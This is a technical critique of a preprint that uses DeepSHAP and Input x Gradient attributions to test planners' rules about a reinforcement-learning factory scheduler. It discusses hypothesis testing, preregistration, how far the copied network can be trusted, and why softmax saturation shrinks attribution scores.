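The sign that the hypotheses predict when another product is critical may also be wrong, as a toy scheduler with only products 5 and 8 shows. It gives each product a logit equal to its criticality and adds 0.5 for the product made last. Product 5 was made last and has a criticality of 0, while product 8 has a criticality of 1.098. The probability of making product 5 is then 0.35, so the scheduler will usually switch to product 8. Without the extra 0.5, the probability would have been 0.25. The flag marking product 5 as the last one made therefore raises its probability by 0.10, even though product 8's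 criticality outweighs the flag.

This scheduler balances setup effort against criticality in a way a planner would recognise, and its flags never have a negative effect on the product they represent. A real network could learn a flag effect that turns negative when another product is urgent, but the reward does little to encourage this, because repeating a product saves a setup whether or not another product is running out.

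The exemptions describe which product the scheduler should choose, while an attribution describes what a feature contributed to a product's probability. Fischer and colleagues do not separate these when they check a second week, week 42, in which the scheduler made only products 4 and 5. The DeepSHAP pattern for product 4's own stock was ambiguous, but fuller stock seemed to favour making more of the product, contrary to the criticality rule. They considered this consistent with the setup rule because the scheduler had made 36 of the 37 lots of product 4 without interruption. The setup rule can explain why the scheduler continued despite the full stock. But a positive score for full stock means that the stock itself raised the probability, which saving a setup does not explain.

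### The same 103 decisions

Fischer and colleagues say they generated the hypotheses "in advance based on domain knowledge". They did write them before interpreting the attributions, and the main clause of each rule follows from the reward. But they had already explored the recorded decisions by counting how often the scheduler made each product, charting the order of production, and comparing average stocks and demands. They had noted that the scheduler made only products with some 24-hour demand and that these had lower stocks than the rest. They then calculated attributions for the same 103 decisions.

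The exemption for switching seems to come partly from this exploration. The preprint first says that the scheduler should avoid constant changes of product. It then observes that the scheduler made products 5 and 8 "with breaks in between", and uses criticality to explain the breaks. The explanation is plausible, and one could have derived it from the reward alone, but the same breaks can't also test it independently.

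The preprint treats the whole dataset as a test set because the network was already trained. A test set guards against a model that has memorised its training data, but here the analysts were testing their own rule on data they had already seen.

A pattern in the recorded decisions could reappear in the attributions. The copied network reproduces all but five of the 103 choices, so if the scheduler nearly always repeated the previous product, the copy must usually favour repeats in those states too, and the attribution method may well credit the last-product flag. The analysts would then find support for the setup rule even if the scheduler did not follow that rule in states outside the run.

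*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) discusses the more extreme practice of inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results, known as HARKing, and warns that presenting an exploratory finding as confirmatory leads to overconfidence, whether or not the researchers meant to mislead. The usual remedy is preregistration, a public, dated record of the hypotheses and analysis plan. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), publication venues for AI research do not require it.

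Checking the new data from week 42 was a good idea, but the hypotheses still had their exemptions, and Fischer and colleagues had set no limit on how many contrary patterns they would accept. They acknowledge that precise rules for recognising significant deviations are missing and suggest modelling them on statistical tests.

### Making the setup rule stronger

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis step by step, using the example of neurons that respond to one feature of an image. Their weakest version is that such neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions, which is too vague to be false. A prediction that these neurons exist could be wrong, but finding some would prove little. A better prediction is that disabling them will reduce the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts which images accuracy will fall on and that the drop will be larger for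 more selective neurons, and it includes a rival hypothesis that makes a different prediction.

The claim that setup effort is central to the scheduler's decisions is too vague for attributions to contradict. A prediction that some last-product flag gets a nonzero score could fail, but almost any trained network would satisfy it. A more useful prediction about the scheduler is that changing the last product from X to another product lowers the probability of X. It still needs to specify the size of the drop, the states in which it should occur, and a rival hypothesis.

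A domain rule can follow the example of the contracts in *EvalRx* (2026), a system that diagnoses failures of large AI models. EvalRx writes a contract for each suspected cause and freezes it before testing. The contract states the claim, the cases it covers, the expected direction, the statistical test, the smallest effect that counts and what would refute the claim. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds that researchers should disclose their trial runs, because they can easily run many versions of an experiment and report the one that worked. Analysts should disclose their trial attributions for the same reason, since they can try a dozen background sets in an afternoon.

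The setup rule could take the following form. The numbers are illustrative, and the factory's planners should help to set them.

| Part of the test | What the analyst fixes in advance |
|---|---|
| States | One state from each of 100 new simulated weeks. The station has just made product X, at least one other product has demand left, and no other product has a criticality above 0.5. |
| Comparison | The same state with the last product changed from X to product 5, or to product 8 if X is product 5 |
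| Direction | X is more probable when X was the last product |
| Smallest effect that matters | A difference of 0.05 in the probability of X |
| Share of states required | More than 80%, which takes at least 87 of the 100 |
| Rival hypothesis | The scheduler repeats X only because X is still critical, so the last product makes no difference |
| Data | None of the 103 recorded decisions and nothing from week 42 |

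The restriction on states replaces the exemption. When no other product is critical, the analyst can't use another product to excuse a negative effect. The cut-off of 0.5 is less than half the criticality at which the scheduler switched to product 8 in the preprint's example. A different value might be better, but nobody may change it after seeing the scores.

The analyst can make this comparison directly with DeepSHAP by using the changed state as the only background state. The two states differ only in the flags for the old and the new last product, so all other features score 0. The two flags' scores sum to the change in the probability of X because DeepSHAP satisfies completeness. Input x Gradient is less suitable because it uses the slope at a single point, while each flag switches between 0 and 1.

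The rule includes a minimum effect because a statistically significant difference can be trivial. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how two attribution methods react when the input values are grouped into bins. Nearly all its pre-specified tests were significant, but the paper notes that significance is easy to reach there, since 120 consistent cases can reveal even small differences. A difference of 0.001 in a product's probability could pass such a test without changing the plan. With the 0.05 threshold, a state also counts against the rule if the scheduler gives X a 99% probability whatever it made last. An analyst who finds this too strict could measure the change in the odds instead, but has to decide that beforehand too.

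*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) provides a useful model for setting the required share. It tests whether a feature helps a model's predictions by replacing the feature's value in each held-out case and recording how much the error grows. An exact sign test then checks whether the median change is above zero, meaning that the feature helped in more than half of the cases. That is a low threshold for something planners call a rule. The test also doesn't measure the direction of a feature's effect on the output, so it could find a flag significant even if the flag made the scheduler avoid repeats.

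The threshold of 87 comes from the binomial distribution, with the bar set at 80%. If the rule held in exactly 80% of such states, it would hold in 87 or more of 100 sampled states about 4.7% of the time. If it held in 90%, it would pass the test about 88% of the time. This calculation requires independent states, so the test uses only one state per week.

The analyst would run the test separately for products 1, 5, 7 and 8, since a rule that held only for product 5 might just reflect a tendency to make product 5. The general rule should count as confirmed only if all four tests succeed. Picking out the successes afterwards would be misleading because some tests can succeed by chance. The study of SHAP in language models included more than 30 tests and found two results below the usual 5% threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce. Requiring four successes is demanding. Even if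 the rule held in 90% of states for every product, all four tests would succeed only about 59% of the time. With 200 weeks per product and a threshold of 170, all four would succeed more than 90% of the time.

The rival needs a criterion as well. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats a question about a model's behaviour as a choice between two non-overlapping sets of possible models. The setup rule and its rival meet this condition if the rival requires changes smaller than 0.05, in either direction, in more than 80% of the states. The same threshold of 87 in 100 can then apply to both. If neither reaches it, the analyst reports that neither was shown. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which set numerical thresholds before analysing small language models, points out that a claim that misses its threshold can't be quietly replaced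 by a weaker one. If the setup rule succeeds in 60 of 100 states, the analyst may not change it to "the scheduler often prefers to repeat a product" and call that confirmed.

An analyst could still choose a cut-off or a set of states that favours the preferred answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for treating explanations as statistical claims, acknowledges that its framework can't prevent such choices and recommends that researchers report them so that readers can judge. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. The 103 recorded decisions are well suited to exploratory work, and an analyst could use them to choose a sensible cut-off before simulating the new weeks.

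## Which attribution patterns count as support

Fischer and colleagues judged product by product whether the patterns in the DeepSHAP plots and Input x Gradient tables fitted the two hypotheses, without using a threshold such as 87 states in 100. These are their findings for the four products that the scheduler made.

| Product | DeepSHAP | Input x Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fits both rules. Having just made product 1 and having little of it in stock both favour making it. | Fits both rules. Its own stock scores −0.098 and its own flag +0.078. |
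| 5 | Fits both rules, apart from a few stray dots. Fuller stocks of products 1, 7 and 8 also favour making it. | Fits both rules. Its own stock scores −0.17 and its own flag +0.10. |
| 7 | Fits both rules in one direction only. Not having just made product 7 counts against making it, and so does full stock. | Fits the criticality rule, but with low scores. Its own flag is not in the top ten. |
| 8 | Fits the criticality rule. Fits the setup rule mostly in one direction. | Fits the criticality rule, "but not with total confidence". Does not fully support the setup rule. |

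They concluded that DeepSHAP matched the hypotheses more often overall. Their verdict on product 8 is less settled than it looks in the table, because elsewhere they call that product's Input x Gradient scores too low for any conclusion. Even so, the product's own stock has the largest score in all four lists.

Several kinds of pattern went into these judgements, and some are much better evidence than others.

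### Colours in the summary plot

In a summary plot, a row of dots supports a rule if its colours are ordered as the rule predicts. For a product's own stock, the red dots (high stock) should be on the left, where scores are negative, and the blue dots (low stock) on the right. Fischer and colleagues report this pattern for products 1, 5 and 8. This pattern is better evidence than an average score because it shows the scores at both high and low stock.

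Product 7 shows why both high and low stock matter. Full stock of product 7 counts against making it, but at low stock the scores stay close to zero, apart from a single dot. The criticality rule is mainly about low stock, so the part of the pattern that a planner cares about is missing. The preprint explains this by how rarely the scheduler made product 7. That may be right, but then the plot has too few cases to confirm the rule for this product.

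Flags need to be read differently because they have only two values. If product 8's flag is on in 12% of the background states, a linear model with weight $w$ on the flag gives it an attribution of $-0.12w$ when it is off and $+0.88w$ when it is on. Both numbers come from the same weight, so blue dots on the left and red dots on the right count as one finding, no matter how many dots there are.

In this linear case, the few dots with the flag on should also be the furthest from zero. For product 8, Fischer and colleagues found only a few dots on the positive side and said this was because the scheduler had made just 13 lots of it. The small number of lots limits how many dots can have the flag on, but it would not explain a dot with the flag on and a score near zero. If the plot has such dots, the flag's effect depends heavily on the other features, and the analyst should find out which ones.

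A summary plot also loses the order of the decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an alternative in which researchers calculate SHAP values for each state of an episode and plot each feature's importance over time. For the appliance run, such a plot would show what happened to the scores at the six changes of product. In product 5's summary plot, two dots go against the trend for product 8's flag and two for product 1's flag. Those dots are a small share of the 103 decisions, but if they belong to changes of product, they are among the few that provide any evidence about when the scheduler switches.

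### Counting the signs

Input x Gradient gives one signed average per feature, so readers can count how often the sign is as predicted. The preprint does not include this count. The count below covers the ten highest-ranked features for each of the four products the scheduler made, 40 entries in all. "Another product" means any product other than the one the list is for.

| Feature | Predicted sign | Entries | With the predicted sign |
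|---|---|---|---|
| The product's own stock | − | 4 | 4 |
| Stock of another product that the scheduler made | + | 7 | 7 |
| Stock of another product that it never made | + | 12 | 6 |
| The product's own demand | + | 5 | 4 |
| Demand for another product | − | 7 | 7 |
| The product's own last-product flag | + | 2 | 2 |
| Another product's last-product flag | − | 1 | 1 |
| Fill level of the whole buffer | none | 2 | – |

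The clearest result is for a product's own stock, which has a negative score for all four products and ranks first in three of the lists and second in the other. More stock of a product therefore tends to make the copied network less likely to select that product, as the criticality rule predicts.

For other products' stocks, 13 of 19 entries have the predicted sign. A fair coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak support. All seven entries for products that the scheduler made have the predicted sign, compared with six of the twelve for products it never made. A fair coin would get seven out of seven less than 1% of the time.

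The coin is a poor comparison, however, because the entries are not independent. If the scores are for probabilities, as they almost certainly are, one feature's scores for all eight products must sum to about 0. The stock of product 8 scores −0.178 for making product 8, +0.12 for making product 5 and +0.067 for making product 7. The two positive scores nearly cancel the negative one, so they add little separate evidence. Similarly, the stock of product 5 scores −0.17 for making product 5, and +0.132 and +0.032 for making products 8 and 1. So the eleven entries about the stocks of products 1, 5, 7 and 8 contain at most four separate findings.

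The same constraint explains the even split among the products that the scheduler never made. Product 6 had almost no chance of being chosen, and the score of its stock for making product 6 is only about −0.00003. The stock's scores for the other products therefore have to cancel out, so some of them had to have the "wrong" sign whatever the network had learned. They do cancel out, with −0.06 for product 5 and −0.017 for product 7 against +0.049 for product 8 and +0.024 for product 3.

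Strictly applied, the criticality rule predicts no effect for these stocks. Products 2, 3, 4 and 6 had no net demand for the next 24 hours, so their criticality was 0 however full their stocks were. If the scheduler had learned the ratio exactly, these stocks would not affect its output, but they seem to. A network that only approximates the ratio could have a nonzero slope for them. The stocks were also mostly full, which increases any score that multiplies a slope by the feature's value. Even so, this is probably the clearest departure from the rule in the four lists, and the preprint does not discuss it as one.

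In one case, the preprint's text counts the departure as support. It reports that full stocks of products 8, 1 and 6 all favour making product 5, because those products are then less critical. But the table gives product 6's stock a score of −0.06, which has the opposite sign. The explanation also couldn't apply to product 6, because that product had no criticality to reduce.

These lists give the setup rule much less support. Only three of the 40 entries are flags: those of products 1 and 5 in their own lists, and product 5's flag in the list for product 8. All three have the predicted sign, but three entries are not much evidence. The flags of products 7 and 8 are missing from their own lists, but this is not evidence against the rule, because they may have been on so rarely that their averages shrank.

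### Rank

Fischer and colleagues also expected the features of products that the scheduler made to matter more than those of products it never made. They report support for this because the scores for most of the products it never made are close to zero. This is the wrong comparison. The scores for making product 6 are tiny because it had almost no probability of being chosen, and they don't show how much product 6's *stock* matters when the scheduler chooses product 5.

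The lists for products 1, 5, 7 and 8 allow the right comparison, at least for stocks. Each list could include the stocks of four products that the scheduler made and four that it never made, so each group could appear 16 times across the four lists. Stocks of the products it made appear 11 times, and stocks of the others appear 12 times. The first group does rank higher, with one of its stocks at the top of every list, while no stock from the second group ranks above fourth. So the expectation holds to some extent, though the lists hardly suggest that the scheduler disregards products it never makes.

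Fischer and colleagues also used rank to explain an exception to the criticality rule, in which high long-term demand for product 1 got a positive DeepSHAP score for making product 8. Product 8's stock ranked higher than product 1's demand, which they took as a possible sign that product 8 was more critical. But a feature's rank is an average over the whole run, so it doesn't show how low product 8's stock was at the decisions where product 1's demand was high. The data frame has both numbers for every decision, so they could easily have checked this.

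### Fit with the production order

The recorded run seems to have gone through the products in the order 5, 8, 7, 5, 1, 5, 8. Fischer and colleagues treated a flag's score as plausible when it fitted this order, but the order can justify either a positive or a negative score.

In the DeepSHAP plots, the flag "product 5 was made last" counts in favour of making product 1 and against making product 8. According to the preprint, both scores fit the production order, because product 1 only ever came after product 5, while product 8 came directly after product 5 only twice. But every run of product 8 also began after product 5, so the reason given for product 1's positive score applies to product 8 too. And if two changes from product 5 to product 8 are few enough to justify a negative score, the single change from product 5 to product 1 should also justify one.

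The positive score for product 1 is the opposite of what the setup rule predicts, since going from product 5 to product 1 requires a setup. The change might be especially easy. The factory's list of setup efforts could confirm that, but the preprint doesn't use it.

Fischer and colleagues explain several other exceptions after the fact:

- For product 7, the fill level of the whole buffer has a negative score. They suggest that this may be because the scheduler rarely made product 7. But it rarely made product 1 either, and there the fill level has a positive score.
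- For product 2, which the scheduler never made, not having just made product 5 counts against making it. They find this sensible because, if the scheduler had made product 2, it would probably have done so after product 5.

Any of these explanations could be true, but they came after the scores, and in each case a similar explanation would have fit the opposite sign.

Checking that the attribution scores fit the production order is still useful as a test of the software. If product 5's flag had counted heavily against making product 5 during a run of 33 consecutive lots of it, the analyst would have had reason to suspect a bug or a mislabelled column. But the fit is not evidence for either rule, because the scores of a scheduler with a quite different policy would also fit the order it produced.

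### Agreement between two methods

If DeepSHAP and Input x Gradient agree, the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

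The interviewees said that explanations disagree when they differ in their top features, the order of the features or the signs. Nearly all of them (24) said that scores from different methods are not comparable. Krishna and colleagues then tested six methods on four datasets with eight models and found that the explanations often disagreed.

Their simplest measure is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

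$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}.$$

Feature agreement is defined for a single prediction, but it also works for average rankings. The preprint discusses ten features from the DeepSHAP plot for product 5, apparently the top ten. Feature agreement is 0.5 because five of them are also in the Input x Gradient list: the stocks of products 1, 5 and 8, product 5's own flag, and the 24-hour demand for product 8.

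The two methods' top-ten lists share five features, which is close to what chance would produce. Only about 22 of the 33 features could get a meaningful Input x Gradient score in this run, and two random lists of ten from those 22 would share 4.5 features on average. More encouragingly, all five shared features work in the same direction under both methods.

Much of the mismatch comes from how the methods work. Three of the five features found only in the DeepSHAP list are the flags of products 1, 7 and 8, which Input x Gradient scores as 0 whenever they are off. Three of the five found only in the Input x Gradient list are the stocks of products 3, 4 and 6. These were mostly full and varied less than the other stocks, so they could score highly with Input x Gradient but hardly at all with DeepSHAP.

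Krishna and colleagues also have a measure that compares signs. It would be misleading here because the two methods can assign opposite signs to the same stock even when their scores imply the same effect. An analyst should first translate each score into a statement such as "more stock makes the product less likely".

Agreement between the two methods also can't rule out errors they share, however it is measured. Both methods explained the same copy of the network at the same 103 states, so if the copy was faulty, or if those states were a poor test of the rule, both would be wrong.

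### Why matching more often is not a merit

Fischer and colleagues concluded that DeepSHAP suited their data better, and some of their reasons are good. Its summary plot shows the effects of high and low values separately, and the software draws it without extra work. They also note weaknesses, including that DeepSHAP performs worse for products with few cases and occasionally produces unrealistic points when features depend on each other.

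But they also count it in DeepSHAP's favour that it matched the hypotheses more often. That can't be a reason to prefer a method while the hypotheses are still being tested. If the scheduler broke the criticality rule, the better method would match less often. DeepSHAP may also have matched more often because a cloud of dots leaves more room for interpretation than a signed number.

To compare the methods fairly, an analyst needs a case with a known answer. The toy scheduler with products 5 and 8 would be a suitable first case because its formula is fully known. The better method is the one that recovers this formula, including the parts that differ from the planner's expectations.

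### The copied network and the second week

All of these patterns describe the rebuilt copy of the network, which agreed with the original at 98 of the 103 decisions, or 95%. That rate alone can't show that the copy changes product when the original does. The run seems to contain only six changes of product, so always repeating the previous product would match the scheduler at 96 of the 102 decisions after the first, or 94%.

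The preprint doesn't specify which five decisions differed, and this matters a great deal. They might have been close calls of little importance if they fell in the middle of the long runs of product 5. But if they fell at the changes of product, the copy got nearly all the changes wrong, and its attributions are a poor guide to how the real scheduler switches. The five row numbers would show where the differences fell.

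The problem would be worse with a more distant stand-in. When only the recorded decisions are available, the preprint's workflow allows an analyst to train a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on them and explain the forest instead of the scheduler. The forest could reach 94% just by repeating the last product. Its attributions would strongly support the setup rule, even if the real scheduler had kept making product 5 only because that product was critical.

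Fischer and colleagues repeated the analysis on week 42, which came from real production. The copy differed from the original in two cases that week. The DeepSHAP scores again fitted the rules, except for the ambiguous pattern for product 4's stock. The Input x Gradient scores did not support the rules, and Fischer and colleagues thought this was because the scheduler had made only two products. They still considered the setup rule confirmed for product 4 because that product's own flag had a positive score, although the flag is not among the ten features listed for product 4.

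Their reason for setting aside the Input x Gradient result applies equally to DeepSHAP, which was used on the same two-product week. The second week's result is therefore best read as mixed.

### Plausibility to experts

An explanation can also gain support by making sense to people who know the factory. Fischer and colleagues adapted their workflow from one by Tchuente and colleagues for business uses of AI. In the original workflow, domain experts validate the results, and everyone involved should find them sensible. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* also appeals to plausibility, but combines SHAP with sensitivity analysis and perturbation tests.

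Planners are good at catching certain mistakes, such as a plot in which full stock of product 8 favours making more of it. Their approval is weaker evidence than their objections, because the hypotheses came from the same knowledge they use to judge the explanation. A plot that matches the hypotheses will look plausible to them whether or not it describes the network correctly.

One interviewee in the study by Krishna and colleagues gave an example of two explanations for the same loan denial. In one, bankruptcy counted towards the denial, and in the other it counted against it. The interviewee said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second, even though the prediction was the same. The interviewee was using the expected sign to decide whether to trust the model, when the explanation was supposed to help with that decision.

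Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. Their paper cites earlier work with similarly discouraging results. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists did not understand the leading interpretability techniques well and could not use them effectively to debug models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

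These studies involved data scientists and other users, not production planners, so the percentages may not carry over. Planners know much more about their own factory than a data scientist knows about a stranger's loan application, but they probably know less about attribution methods. They would need that knowledge to notice that an attribution's plausible sign came from the choice of reference.

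Fischer and colleagues note that people prefer explanations that fit their view of the world, and acknowledge that they did not test their own explanations with users. An easy test would be to show planners a mix of unlabelled plots, some from the trained scheduler and some from the same network with random weights. If the planners found both kinds equally sensible, their approval of the trained scheduler's plots would mean very little.

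Another approach is to build a scheduler that needs less explaining afterwards. Immordino and Susto (2025) propose this in *An Inherently Explainable Approach for Reinforcement Learning Based Dispatching* for semiconductor factories, where products pass through the same machines several times and many tools can handle only certain products. To reduce tardiness, among other aims, they use CMA-ES, an algorithm that improves a network's weights through repeated variation and selection. They evaluate the policies in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a real factory. An explainable policy would avoid some of the problems with copies and references, but planners would still have to check whether it follows their rules.

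### What happens after a match or a mismatch

The preprint's workflow ends with a validity check that has three outcomes, drawn as a traffic light:

- **Green:** the attributions fit the hypotheses. The analyst presents the hypotheses to stakeholders as an interpretation of the scheduler's behaviour, and continues to monitor it.
- **Yellow:** the attributions fit only partly. The analyst compares them with descriptive statistics and knowledge of the factory. If these support the attributions, the analyst revises the hypotheses and tests them again, preferably on new data.
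- **Red:** the attributions do not fit. The analyst questions the attribution method and may try others. If the mismatch persists, the scheduler itself may be at fault, and its developers should look at it.

The advice to retest on new data is sound, and so is the reminder that a mismatch can come from the rule, the method or the scheduler. But under this scheme only a mismatch triggers an investigation. A match can be wrong for the same reasons, such as a faulty copy or an unsuitable reference, yet it goes straight to the stakeholders. As a result, an analyst who follows the workflow will tend to correct only the errors that count against a rule.

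Trying other methods after a mismatch further raises the chance that a false rule will appear supported. If a false rule has a one-in-five chance of fitting the scores from any single method, and the methods err independently, an analyst who tries up to three methods will find a fit about half the time. Real methods share some of their errors, so the true figure would be lower, but still above one in five. The analyst should therefore report every method tried, including those whose scores did not fit the rule.

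The evidence from the two weeks looks yellow under the preprint's colour scheme. Input x Gradient did not fully support the setup rule for product 8, and it did not support the rules in week 42. Fischer and colleagues still wrote that they had validated the explanations and could now present the hypotheses to stakeholders.

They acknowledge many of the study's other limits. An expert still has to write the hypotheses and compare them with the scores by hand, and there are no formal criteria for a good hypothesis. They did not measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation follows the network's actual behaviour. Some cases went against their hypotheses. They had not tried the workflow in other industries, and they expect it to be hard to use where data are scarce.

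An analyst could fix the workflow's main weakness by examining the matches as closely as the mismatches. For each pattern that fits, the analyst would look up the number, identify the decisions behind it, and ask whether the opposite sign would have been explained away. In the appliance study, looking up the number would have been enough to catch the sign of product 6's stock.

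## When attribution values are small or ambiguous

Fischer and colleagues set aside some of their Input x Gradient results because the scores were "too low". They did not define "too low", and no single cut-off could reproduce their verdicts.

### The verdicts and the numbers

The table covers the Input x Gradient lists for the first week. Each total is the sum of the ten scores in a product's list, ignoring their signs.

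| Product | Lots made | Largest score | Total | Verdict in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 or more | −0.17 | 0.74 | Supports both rules |
| 8 | 13 | −0.178 | 0.666 | Too low for a conclusion |
| 1 | 12 or fewer | −0.098 | 0.395 | Supports both rules |
| 7 | 11 or fewer | +0.067 | 0.255 | Supports the criticality rule, but elsewhere too small to interpret |
| 3 | 0 | −0.066 | 0.255 | Having just made product 1 lowers the chance of product 3 |
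| 6 | 0 | −0.00006 | 0.0002 | Too low |
| 4 | 0 | −0.00003 | 0.0001 | Too small |
| 2 | 0 | −0.00000005 | 0.0000002 | Too small |

Product 8's two largest scores, −0.178 and +0.132, were judged too low, while smaller scores of −0.098 and +0.078 were judged enough to support both rules for product 1. Product 3, which the scheduler never made, has the same total as product 7.

Fischer and colleagues say the scores are small because the scheduler rarely made those products. But product 8, with 13 lots, has nearly the same total score as product 5, with at least 66.

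Product 3's largest score, −0.066, belongs to the flag for product 1. This flag was on at no more than 12 of the 103 decisions and scored 0 at the rest. If −0.066 is an average over the whole run, the flag's average score when it was on must have been −0.57 or lower. A probability that stays near 0 can hardly have such a steep slope, so the copied network must have given product 3 a substantial probability after some lots of product 1, even though the factory had no net demand for product 3 that week.

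This weakens the conclusion about product 1. The Input x Gradient evidence that product 1 follows the setup rule is the same flag's score of +0.078 for making product 1. If the scores are for probabilities, a feature's eight scores sum to about 0, so roughly 85% of the probability the flag adds to product 1 is taken from product 3. If an action mask barred product 3 in the original scheduler, this shift from product 3 to product 1 happened only in the copy. The five disagreements between the copy and the original could then be decisions where the copy chose product 3.

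Large scores can mislead as well. The demand for product 5 up to the end of the planning period ranks fourth for product 5 and third for product 1. Its average over the run was 1.000000, so the feature was probably stuck at the top of its scale. A feature that never changes can't explain why the scheduler made product 5 at one decision and product 8 at another, but Input x Gradient still gives it a score. DeepSHAP would give it no score if the background data came from the same run, and the feature is indeed missing from the top ten in the DeepSHAP plot for product 5.

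Fischer and colleagues do suggest one possible cut-off, which is for monitoring software to send an alert when a score breaks the 68–95–99.7 rule. This rule gives the shares of a normal distribution within one, two and three standard deviations of its average. They don't apply it to their own lists, and it would not have helped much. With 33 features, 8 products and 103 decisions there are 27,192 scores, so about 73 would fall outside three standard deviations by chance even if all of them were normally distributed. The rule also picks out unusual scores, which may not be the important ones.

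### Product 4 in the second week

In week 42 the scheduler made 37 lots of product 4 and 30 of product 5. Product 4's largest Input x Gradient score was about −0.000000004, and product 5's was −0.032, more than seven million times as large. Rarity can't explain product 4's smaller score, because the scheduler made product 4 more often.

The copy disagreed with the original only twice that week, so it must have chosen product 4 at 35 or more decisions. For the scores to be this small, its probability for product 4 must have been within about a billionth of 1 at those decisions and equally close to 0 at the others. A network could produce probabilities this extreme, but the list could also belong to a different product, since it looks just like the lists for products that the scheduler never made. Checking the copy's probability for product 4 at a few decisions would show which explanation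 is right.

Fischer and colleagues counted a positive flag score in favour of the setup rule for product 4. That score lies outside the top ten, so it can't be larger than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the first week, they had called scores a hundred thousand times larger too small to interpret.

They also said that the stocks of products 7 and 2 had conflicting scores for products 4 and 5. But opposite scores are normal when only two products have any chance of being chosen. The published lists also don't show this conflict, since product 7's stock has a positive score in both and product 2's stock appears only in the list for product 5.

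### Why a firm choice gets a tiny score

The softmax function explains most of this. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the slope of one probability with respect to one logit:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same action and 0 otherwise. The slope of a probability with respect to its own logit is therefore $p_i(1-p_i)$. It is largest at a probability of 0.5 and disappears towards 0 and 1.

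Suppose a scheduler can make only product 5 or product 8, and a feature affects only the logit of product 8. Its value times the slope of that logit is 1. The Input x Gradient score for making product 8 then depends on which output the analyst explains:

| Probability of product 8 | Score for the probability | Score for the logarithm of the probability | Score for the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
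| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 |

The feature has the same effect on the logit in every row, but its score for the probability falls from 0.25 to a millionth once the scheduler's choice is nearly certain. The feature in a rule that the scheduler follows with near certainty can therefore score close to zero. Such a score correctly shows that a slight change in the feature wouldn't change the choice, but it doesn't show that the network doesn't use the feature.

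With eight products the same thing happens. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a formula for Grad-CAM, a method that draws heat maps over images, and the same algebra holds for Input x Gradient. Write $R_i$ for a feature's score on the logit of product $i$. Its score on the probability is

$$R_i^{\text{prob}} = p_i \sum_{k \neq i} p_k\,(R_i - R_k).$$

The factor $p_i$ shrinks every score of a product that the scheduler almost never chooses. If the scheduler is nearly certain to choose product $i$, all the other $p_k$ are tiny, so the sum shrinks instead.

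This would account for the tiny scores of products 2, 4 and 6, assuming the preprint explained probabilities. If the differences between the logit scores were around 5, for example, product 2's largest score would correspond to a probability of about one in 100 million. The list would then show only that the scheduler didn't make product 2, which is already clear from the production record.

DeepSHAP shrinks scores differently because it accounts for the whole change in output from the reference. Suppose one feature takes the probability from 0.5 at the reference to 0.999999 at the actual state, and the logit is proportional to the feature. DeepSHAP gives the feature a score of about 0.5, while Input x Gradient gives it about 0.000014. This may be why DeepSHAP produced a readable plot for product 4 in week 42.

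DeepSHAP's scores for a probability must add up to the probability minus its background average. If a product's probability is always close to zero, its scores add up to almost zero at every decision. Even for a likely product, an input with a stronger effect on the logit can get a lower score. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, two inputs are added together and a sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability. If the inputs are 50 and 0, the first gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, because the probability is already close to 1 and can hardly rise further.

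### Which output to explain instead

Raw logits don't shrink, but attributions based on them can mislead. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an image classifier altered to add the same quantity to every logit. This quantity depends strongly on one corner of the network's last pooling layer. The alteration badly distorts the heat maps for the logits but leaves the probabilities and their heat maps unchanged.

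Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could also produce networks with the same probabilities and very different logit slopes. They generally prefer to explain probabilities, partly because the usual training loss for classifiers depends on the logits only through the probabilities. They make an exception for methods whose gradients vanish when the output saturates, and Input x Gradient is such a method. They propose the logarithm of the probability as a third option. This solves the problem for unlikely actions, but the attributions still shrink when the action is almost certain, as the table shows.

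The log-odds avoid both problems. For product $i$ against all the others, they are

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = z_i - \log\sum_{k \neq i} e^{z_k}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the score, and the score doesn't shrink as the scheduler becomes certain. If the scheduler has an action mask, the sum should include only the products that the mask allows. For the copied network, this would remove the competition between products 1 and 3 if product 3 had been barred in the original.

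The software should calculate the log-odds directly from the logits. Networks often use single-precision numbers, which round a probability of 0.999999999 to exactly 1, and the formula on the left then divides by zero.

The probabilities are still worth reporting alongside the log-odds, because a rise from one in a billion to one in a million is a large change in log-odds but hardly ever changes what the factory makes. A high score for the log-odds and a tiny score for the probability mean that the feature affects the network's output, but not enough to change this particular choice. An analyst could calculate both scores for the two recorded weeks from the existing copy without retraining.

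### The same value with scores of both signs

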